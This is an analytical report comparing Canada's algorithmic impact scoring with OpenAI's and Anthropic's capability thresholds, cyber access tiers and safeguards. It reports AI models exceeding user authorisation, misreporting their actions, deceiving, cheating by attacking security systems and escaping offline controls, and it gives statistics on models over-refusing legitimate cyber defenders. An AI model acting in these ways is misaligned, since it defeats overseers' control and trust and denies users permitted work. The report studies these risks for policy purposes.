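The affected range widens as the risk rises, and it includes more than half of the possible scores in Level IV, where a mistaken downgrade could do the most damage.

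The deduction gives departments a reason to build in safeguards early, and it is reasonable to treat a carefully run system differently from a careless one. But the points measure how many safeguards a department has, not whether they address the main danger. A department could consult nobody, lose all 10 points for consultation and still reach 62. It could also use points for record-keeping and privacy to avoid Level III, where a person must make the final decision. Good records help people investigate a wrong decision, but they don't prevent it.

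The all-or-nothing rule also gives departments different incentives depending on their mitigation scores. A department with 60 points will look hard for two more, but one with 30 gains nothing from adding a few good safeguards. A deduction that grew gradually with the mitigation score would reward both.

### What each level requires

At every level, departments must consult their lawyers before developing a system, test and monitor its results, and offer people a way to challenge decisions. Other duties increase with the level, and the table shows the main ones in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applied until the amendments of June 2025.

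| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
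| Explanation | General explanation on a website | Individual explanation of any refusal | Individual explanation of any refusal | Individual explanation of any refusal |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and repeated courses, with a check on completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

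Seven months before those amendments, officials proposed raising the requirements for the lowest level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would require even a Level I system to have a notice, some staff training and approval from the senior official in charge of the programme. The draft keeps the rule that a person must make the final decision at the top two levels, and adds that people must review the system's recommendations for accuracy. The final wording may differ from the draft, though the Government of Canada describes the 2025 amendments as strengthening "senior-level accountability". As of May 2026, the kind of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depended on the level.

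The biggest step is from Level II to Level III, where an official has to decide every case. A department that automates to save staff time may then lose much of the saving, so 50% is the cut-off departments have most reason to stay below. A raw score in the 90s is close enough to that cut-off for the deduction to matter.

No score automatically bans a project. Senior decision-makers can refuse approval at Levels III and IV, but the questionnaire mostly sets conditions for projects that go ahead. As in the deterrence model, because approval is fairly certain, the review is more likely to discourage projects with small benefits than projects with large risks, unless the conditions make a risky project unattractive.

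### An assessment of employment insurance claims

A published assessment from Canada's employment insurance programme, which supports people who have lost their jobs, shows how the scoring works. An officer may have to recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about a claim. This has produced about 300,000 pieces of work a year since 2013, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic.

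To reduce the backlog, the department trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close the claims in the "no change" group, and officers can work on the rest.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the system a score of 30, which places it in Level I. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, so the points do not exactly match the current ones. Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data. Using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other computer systems added 4 points each. The five questions about effects on rights, equality, health, income and the environment added 1 point each, because the department answered "little to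 no impact" to all five. The department earned 29 points for safeguards and got no deduction from the score.

At Level I, the system did not need peer review, notice to claimants, staff training or approval to operate. The project description nevertheless refers to the "rigorous approval process" that the directive requires.

The department says the model identifies "no change" claims accurately 90% of the time. If this means that nine in ten claims with that label really need no change, then 100 of every 1,000 closed claims should have been changed. The assessment rates the effect on people's economic interests as little or none, even though the worst case it describes is someone entitled to a higher benefit getting the "no change" label. That rating may be fair if the sums are small, but the assessment gives no amounts.

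The department also describes the system as partial automation that supports an officer. This description fits the claims that officers examine, but it fits the closed claims less well because staff check only a random sample of them. Officers will recalculate any claim if the claimant asks, which is a useful safeguard, but a claimant who gets no notice has little reason to ask.

Other answers are hard to reconcile. The department scored 4 risk points because the system connects to other IT systems, but claimed a safeguard point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other. It said the algorithm would not be difficult to explain, but also that the system could not produce reasons for its recommendations. It gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog in answer to three of the questions about why the impacts would be small or brief.

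Level I may still have been the right rating, since the model works on old claims, officers can override it and people can challenge the outcome. The disputed answers also make little difference to the result. If the department had scored one more point on each of the five impact questions, the total would have been 35, and Level II starts at 43 on the current scale. This supports the rating, but it also shows how little the expected effects on people can count toward the total.

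Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* uses the same version of the questionnaire and places an AI assistant for a backlog of pay cases in Level II, one level above the previous project. Both projects aim to clear a backlog of payment work, but only the pay case assistant needed an outside expert.

### Who checks the answers

Departments score their own systems. They know the most about those systems, and a central office would need a lot of staff to fill in every questionnaire. But departments also have the most to gain from a low score. A department that wants to avoid the duties of a higher level can lower its score without lying, because many questions call for judgement, such as whether clients are "particularly vulnerable" or whether an effect is "moderate".

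The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. But a team that knows little about its system can score lower on risk than a team that has studied the same system carefully. CISA avoids this problem in its rule for software flaws by asking for the most reasonable assumption.

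Suppose a system would score 90 points if its designers could answer every question, but at the design stage they haven't decided whether it will use personal information, draw on several sources or connect to other systems. In the employment insurance assessment, the answers to these three questions were worth 12 points in total. If the designers choose the zero-point answer to each, the score falls to 78, or 46%, and the system starts in Level II instead of Level III.

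Departments must complete the questionnaire again before the system goes into use, which should correct such gaps. But by then the team has designed and built the system around the duties of the lower level. Adding a human decision-maker then would be expensive, so the people answering the questions have a stronger reason to keep the score down than they had at the start. A rule that gave unknown answers the highest score, or a middle one, would encourage teams to find the answers early. It would also push some harmless projects up a level, but only until their teams supplied the missing facts.

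Peer reviewers are the main check on the score. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a reviewer first compares the questionnaire answers with the evidence and confirms the level. If they don't match, the reviewer should stop until the department resolves the mismatch. The reviewer then examines the data, the model, fairness, privacy and security, and writes a report. At Level IV, reviewers must produce at least two independent reports.

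But this check starts only at Level II, so nobody outside the project has to review a system rated Level I that belongs in Level II. The lowest ratings therefore get the least scrutiny, even though understating a system's impact saves the most work there. The Treasury Board Secretariat's technology office oversees compliance, and departments may have to show evidence, but only if someone requests it. Outside checks on a random sample of Level I assessments would reduce this weakness without burdening every small project.

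The department also chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and asks reviewers to disclose it. It recommends experts from outside the department and warns that two departments reviewing each other's systems could look biased. These precautions are reasonable, but a reviewer who hopes for more work still has a reason to give a favorable review. Having the central office assign the reviewer would weaken that incentive.

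Departments must also post their final answers online, so an outsider can notice that one system is both connected and closed. This check works only if somebody reads the answers and the department has to respond. If many departments slanted their answers to lower their scores, the scores would probably cluster just below the cut-offs, but this would be hard to detect in a small number of assessments.

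### How many departments comply

By spring 2024, four years after compliance became mandatory for new systems, departments had published only 18 assessments. In November 2025 the federal AI register listed 409 systems.

Calculating a compliance rate would require counting the systems that fall under the directive and checking which of them have a published assessment. The available figures do not show that departments skipped more than 95% of the assessments they owed, because the figures are more than a year apart and cover different sets of systems. Many uses of AI, such as spam filters and tools for summarising news, fall outside the directive. The directive also covers software that does not use AI, which an AI register would not be expected to list. Even so, it is hard to believe that the roughly 97 institutions under the directive had only 18 qualifying systems among them.

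Departments have since published more assessments. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes the immigration department's assessments for facial recognition in passport processing (August 2025) and study permit extensions (November 2025). Earlier ones cover work permits and emergency travel for Ukrainians. These decisions are significant and affect many people, so the requirement has reached some of the most important systems. According to Kaye, the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the federal police have also assessed systems.

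The gaps were known by 2022, when the government consulted more than 30 groups about the directive. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's summary of the first phase, participants wanted a public register of automated decision systems, stronger oversight, and assessments that were better and easier to find. They also asked officials to examine whether the existing requirements worked. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, written to support the consultations, listed peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges.

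### Whether the process changes projects

The Government of Canada's account of improvements mostly covers changes to the rules. It says that the 2025 amendments made systems and their effects more transparent and improved testing and monitoring. The new questionnaire asks for more detail about systems, algorithms and impacts, and gives departments more space to explain their answers. More space would not have helped much in the employment insurance case, because the department repeated itself in the space it had. The government's timeline gives no example of a project that became safer, slower or impossible because of the process.

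Published assessments are also a poor source of such examples. A department completes the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, but it only has to publish the second version online. If the first score led the team to collect less personal data or add a human check, the published version would show only the improved design. A team that abandoned its system after seeing the first score would not have to publish anything, because the requirement applies to systems that go into use. The University of California study of review boards had the same limitation.

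The employment insurance assessment, for example, lists spot checks and recalculation on request as safeguards, but it does not show whether the department added them because of the questionnaire or had planned them anyway.

Readers could learn more from the peer reviews. A reviewer must separate major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department must then prepare a response listing its corrections and commitments. It must publish the report, or at least a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. It does not have to publish its response, so readers may learn what the reviewer objected to but not what the department did about it.

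Reviews also take time, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives one to three months as an example of how long to allow. This is a planning figure, not a measured delay, and a review that runs alongside other work need not hold up a launch. Still, the figure suggests that moving from Level I to Level II could add much more time to a small project than the questionnaire itself does.

The 2024 draft of the directive would have produced better evidence. It required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. It also required the central office to publish a yearly summary of what departments report. With these records, researchers could compare systems just above and just below a cut-off to see whether the extra duties lead to fewer wrong decisions. To measure how much useful work is lost,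 they would also need the first version of each questionnaire and a list of the projects that departments dropped.

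## OpenAI's capability thresholds and its levels of access for security work

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rates the most dangerous things a general-purpose model could do. It cannot rate the model by the decisions it will affect, as Canadian departments do with their software, because customers choose most of the model's uses after release. For computer-security work, where attackers and defenders need much the same help, OpenAI also sorts users into levels of access.

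### The dangers OpenAI tracks

The rules for rating models are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). They cover only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a dangerous ability if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the AI system to the harm.
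- **Measurable:** tests can track how close a model is to enabling the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale above.
- **Net new:** people could not cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the damage is immediate, or nobody has a practical way to prevent it once the process has begun.

The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI stopped tracking political persuasion under the framework because it did not fit the criteria, and now deals with it through usage rules. Help with nuclear weapons is on a secondary list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study it outside a classified setting. A danger can therefore be left off the main list because it is hard to test, even if it would be catastrophic.

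The comparison with 2021 is useful because the baseline doesn't move. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, each increase in danger could look small while the total grew. OpenAI may make one exception and relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

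OpenAI judged its 2026 models against the thresholds in this second version of the framework, which dates from April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, much of which goes back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### The High and Critical thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of risk. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger.

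| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
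| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

At the High level, OpenAI must meet a set standard of computer security. For weapons and cyberattacks, it must also have adequate safeguards against misuse before release. Before OpenAI uses a model with High cyber ability widely inside the company, it must have further safeguards against the model acting on its own.

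At the Critical level, the duties begin during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards a Critical model needs. Version 2 doesn't specify them, because OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, points out this gap and also objects that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

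OpenAI's thresholds apply to each area separately, so good results in one area can't offset bad results in another, as they can with Canada's points. A model rated Critical in cybersecurity keeps that rating even if its biology capabilities are low. Safeguards don't lower the rating either, but they affect whether OpenAI may release the model.

### Who decides

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. It uses the strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. It treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to get dangerous work from it. Experts can then test the model in more depth.

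The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, the group also judges the safeguards. For safeguards against misuse, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access will not do harm. It relies on the last argument when it gives vetted users fewer restrictions, a practice called trusted access.

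The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI promises outside testing only when it thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available.

As in Canada, the organisation that wants to launch a system also rates it, and a high rating delays the launch. In 2026, OpenAI nevertheless gave its own model the highest rating.

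### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, because of the progress shown in tests over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks step by step with software tools.

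OpenAI already had a reason to be careful, because in July agents taking one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

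Whether OpenAI obeyed its own instruction to halt development is debatable. It stopped the work that fell short of its new controls and let some of the rest continue. This is consistent with the framework if the new controls were the missing Critical standard. But OpenAI wrote the controls after the model existed and decided for itself that Astra met them.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them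 into complete attacks.

The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but the published examples cover far fewer, so the rating involved some judgement. The line was also hard to draw earlier, in August, when OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, as High but not Critical. Yet OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company had used that model to find more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, and others in a database and a mobile system. The ratings may differ partly because the models needed different amounts of human guidance.

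OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In tests with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers, programs that flag or block requests or answers they rate as dangerous, add further protection.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would cheat on very difficult tasks by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But in different tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

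In September, OpenAI released Astra to ordinary customers with strict safeguards and limited its most advanced security functions to a small group of testers, following the plan reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This creates a stricter tier that users do not apply for, and the announcement does not explain how an account enters or leaves it.

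OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review a paused action and continue, but when the safeguards interrupt a task run through the API, the task stops. A mistaken interruption is therefore probably more disruptive for a business that runs the model unattended.

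### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model in the series. The company had planned to launch it in October.

The problem was the model's behaviour, not a new level of dangerous ability. In some internal tests it exceeded the user's authorisation without asking, and it did not always accurately report what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

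According to Mint, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in the model becoming less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task got hard. A persistent model is more useful, but it may also keep going when it should stop to ask. A review of capability alone could have missed this risk, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached the highest cyber threshold and OpenAI had released it.

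In another incident, on 20 September, eight days before the announcement, a different research model got around the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If this alert was top priority, they missed that deadline by about two hours.

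OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The company has since built a control to stop a research model's output faster. It can do so within 35 seconds of an instruction, which somebody still has to give.

By November 2026, OpenAI had divided its reviews into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. The paper acknowledges that the requirements slow releases and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back.

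The series continued, and OpenAI's help page for security users listed GPT-6.2 Astra among the supported models as of November. Users therefore lost only one version, and OpenAI has published no estimate of the effect on them.

### Why the wording of a request is not enough

Suppose a company learns that its web server has a flaw and wants to know whether anyone could break in through it. Its security team might ask an AI model to write a test attack. A criminal could make the same request in the same words. The important difference is that the security team has permission to attack the server, but the request alone can't prove this because a criminal could claim to have permission too.

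Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how this affects defenders. They took 2,390 requests from defenders in the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students protect live computer systems from professional attackers. They counted deflections and vague answers as refusals too.

| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
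| With attack-related words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With a statement that the user was authorised or on the defending team | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| With both attack-related words and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% |

The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, and none of those about reading logs. Refusals are especially harmful in the first two kinds of work because a team under attack may not have time to rephrase a request.

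Defenders who said they had permission were refused more often. They may also have been asking for riskier things, but the statements themselves seem to have caused much of the difference, since the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers removed them and kept the tasks the same. A model may have learnt to associate such claims with attempts to trick it. That association is reasonable because anyone can type the claim, but it leaves honest users with no way to explain their requests.

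Most refusals came from requests without any attack-related words. The overall refusal rate implies that only about 5% of requests contained such words, so the other requests account for roughly 250 of the 291 refusals. The 50% figure must come from an even smaller group. Campbell and colleagues also found that a request's overall meaning predicted refusals well, while the listed words and claims of authorisation predicted them little better than chance. Banning fewer words would therefore not solve the problem.

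The study tested three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. These rates do not measure how often OpenAI's 2026 models refuse. The underlying problem remains, because newer models still cannot verify permission from the text alone.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, July 2026) tested probes, which developers can use to block requests. A probe gives each request a danger score based on a model's internal activity. Schwarz trained probes for five openly available models on ordinary examples of harmful and harmless requests, and set each cut-off to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. He then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic.

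The probes caught between 94% and 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked between 69% and 99% of the 70 legitimate ones. They wrongly blocked few of the 250 harmless questions in a standard test set. A developer that tested its probes only on such questions could conclude that they rarely obstruct honest users, even though they obstruct most of those who work on sensitive topics.

These rates are a bigger problem when attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests on a sensitive topic are malicious. Even at the lowest wrongful-blocking rate in the study, a probe would block about 680 honest requests to stop nine or ten malicious ones.

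Other ways of training the probes blocked fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Results improved when Schwarz trained probes on the matched pairs themselves, so developers can teach a detector some of the difference between harmful and legitimate tasks. He used 450 pairs across the main set and three others. AI models wrote all of the pairs, which were then reviewed by hand, and they may not resemble real traffic. He did not test chatbots' refusals or any company's complete set of safeguards. OpenAI uses detectors of this general kind, but it trains its own and combines them with other checks.

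### Three levels of access in May 2026

Under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI checks a person or organisation beforehand and then relaxes some safeguards for them. The check provides information that a request lacks. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* set out three levels of access on 7 May 2026, and an OpenAI help page added details in June.

| | GPT-5.5 (default) | GPT-5.5 with trusted access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
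|---|---|---|---|
| Security work it is meant for | Checking and repairing code, planning defences | Also assessing flaws, analysing malicious software and testing repairs | Also authorised attacks to test a system's defences |
| Identity and organisation | No special check | Identity check, with possible questions about the organisation, its security skills and its planned work | Stronger checks and possibly a separate approval |
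| Authorisation | Ordinary usage rules | Only systems the user owns, runs or has explicit permission to test | The same, for a narrower set of approved uses |
| Account security | Ordinary sign-in | Sign-in that resists phishing | The same, with further controls on the account |

GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model in the top access tier, was initially a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse fewer requests than the default GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable.

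From 1 June, individuals who used the most capable and permissive models had to turn on extra account protection. Organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in system resisted phishing. This is sensible because a criminal who cannot pass the checks might try to steal the account of someone who has passed them.

OpenAI compared the access levels by making the same requests at each one. In one example, a user asked for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw. The default model declined and offered safer help, such as a way to check for affected software. With trusted access, the same model wrote the demonstration. When the user then asked to try the attack on a live website, the trusted-access version declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and tried it on a local test system.

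OpenAI chose these two examples, so they illustrate the policy but don't show how consistently the models follow it. They also show how much the top level of access depends on the earlier checks, because the request for a live attack contained no proof that the user had permission. A mistaken approval could therefore do real damage unless monitoring caught it.

### Daybreak and the newer models

In August OpenAI reorganised the two higher levels of access under Daybreak, its programme for security defenders. With Daybreak Blue, general-purpose models refuse fewer requests for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security and covers authorised attacks.

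The company measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or gaining extra control of a system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them by default and 2.0% with Blue access. With Red access, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Blue made almost no difference on these requests, but most of them are the kind of work OpenAI reserves for Red. The figures don't show how much Blue helps someone analyse malicious software or check a repair. They also don't measure wrongful refusals, because OpenAI did not report how many of the requests a legitimate user at each level should have been able to make.

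By November the levels depended on both the user and the model, as the current help page from OpenAI shows.

| Model | Default | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
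| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

A Blue member therefore has to choose between a newer model and fewer refusals. In September, OpenAI said that Blue members would get access to Astra for advanced security work after the first testers did. In November, it was still working on giving them access.

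Individual applicants face more requirements than before. They must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity, protect their account and own a physical security key, a small device used to confirm who is signing in. Existing members had until 1 October to comply. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

Blue approval currently makes almost no difference to Astra's refusals. Under the deterrence model, individuals who mainly want to use Astra may therefore give up on applying, even though the application is short. Blue members probably get so little from the newer models because OpenAI considers these models too dangerous to open up after only the lighter checks.

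After approval, a member still has to enable the lighter safeguards, and an organisation can limit them to certain staff or projects. This limit is useful because some of a security firm's staff, such as its accountants, don't need a model that will write attacks. Members may not pass their access on to customers.

### Who gets access and who is left out

OpenAI's announcements and guides give no figures for applicants, approvals, rejections or waiting times, so outsiders cannot estimate how many legitimate applicants OpenAI turns away or how many dangerous ones it approves.

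Defenders' complaints show that wrongful refusals are a problem, but not how common they are. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had met high refusal rates across frontier models, not only OpenAI's. OpenAI quotes Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, who said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to do over weeks of on-and-off attempts. This suggests that access can be very valuable, although OpenAI selected both the early users and the quotation.

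The rules favour established organisations. OpenAI assesses applicants on identity, risk, intended use and their ability to strengthen security more widely. A large security company can easily show that ability, but a careful researcher who works alone may look less useful even if they pose no more risk. In August OpenAI described both Blue and Red as open to approved individuals. By November individuals could no longer apply for Red, though some might have it as an exception. An independent researcher who tests defences by attacking them can therefore usually get only Blue, which does not cover that work on the newest models.

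The help page sets no nationality requirement. Foreign applicants could still be at a disadvantage if OpenAI finds it harder to verify a small company abroad than a well-known partner such as Cisco or Intel. OpenAI has not published results by country, so this effect is plausible but undocumented.

OpenAI has responded to complaints by saying that the limits are temporary and that it aims to widen access for defenders. In May it said access should broaden as identity checks, limits on approved uses and monitoring improved. In August it presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as an answer to researchers whose requests had been persistently refused. In September it acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. A member whose defensive request is blocked can send the details to customer support, but the help page describes no way to appeal a rejected application.

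## One Anthropic model released under two sets of safeguards

In biology, as in computer security, good uses of a model are hard to tell from bad ones, because research on a treatment can look much like research on a weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic addressed this problem in both fields by releasing one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but a weaker model answers most of their questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without some of these restrictions, and only approved users can use it.

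### From Project Glasswing to general release

Anthropic began by giving Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, to selected security defenders and providers of critical software in April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing. These models are very good at hacking. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes in one Anthropic test to write an attack on a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows.

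Anthropic hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June it decided that they could, and launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing's members. It suspended both models later that month and restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Mythos 5 is less restricted but costs the same as Fable 5.

Fable 5 has new classifiers in four areas: computer security, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and the development of rival frontier models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when a classifier flags a request in the company's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. A developer who sends the same request through the API gets a refusal and the category of reason for it, unless they have arranged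 for another model to take over.

Passing a flagged request to an older, weaker model is a useful compromise between answering it with the newer model and refusing it. Honest users whom the classifier flags by mistake still get the older model's response, and that response gives dishonest users nothing they couldn't already get from the older model.

Anthropic lifts the safeguards one field at a time. Glasswing members get Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. For biologists, the company planned a separate programme that removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cyber ones, so someone who stole a biologist's account would get no extra help with hacking. Anthropic announced only brief entry conditions for this programme. It promised access to vetted users with "targeted beneficial use cases" and planned to enrol a small number of researchers from various life science organisations.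 OpenAI, by contrast, tells applicants to its programme beforehand which identity checks and account protections they will need.

Anthropic also keeps all traffic on both models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. This rule affected businesses whose work was harmless but confidential, and the company relaxed it with the next version of the model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no records kept.

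### The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2:** the model can stand in for the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

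CB-1 resembles OpenAI's High threshold for biology. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 ability, as it did with several earlier models. It concluded that Mythos 5 does not reach CB-2, but found this much harder to judge than for earlier models.

The strongest evidence that the model might have reached CB-2 came from an exercise on protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each had 16 hours and a partner skilled in using language models. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams, and the graders estimated that such plans would take 40 to 95 working days without AI.

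If generalist and specialist teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, and less often if specialists were better. The result therefore suggests the specialists had lost some of their usual advantage. But all six teams had the model, so the exercise did not measure how large that advantage would have been without it.

Other results, however, showed the model's limits. Five teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological attacks, and every plan had critical gaps. Expert testers found that it rarely produced new ideas and often continued with a flawed plan even after identifying the flaw. Anthropic did not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it does not know whether they would work.

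Anthropic rated the model below CB-2 but still added classifiers that restrict advanced biology research, because it thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. Adding restrictions before a model clearly reaches the threshold is sensible when the rating is this uncertain, but it means that biologists could not have predicted from the rating how much of their work Fable 5 would refuse.

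Checks on users also don't prevent theft. Anthropic believes a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the unrestricted model, for example by stealing the weights.

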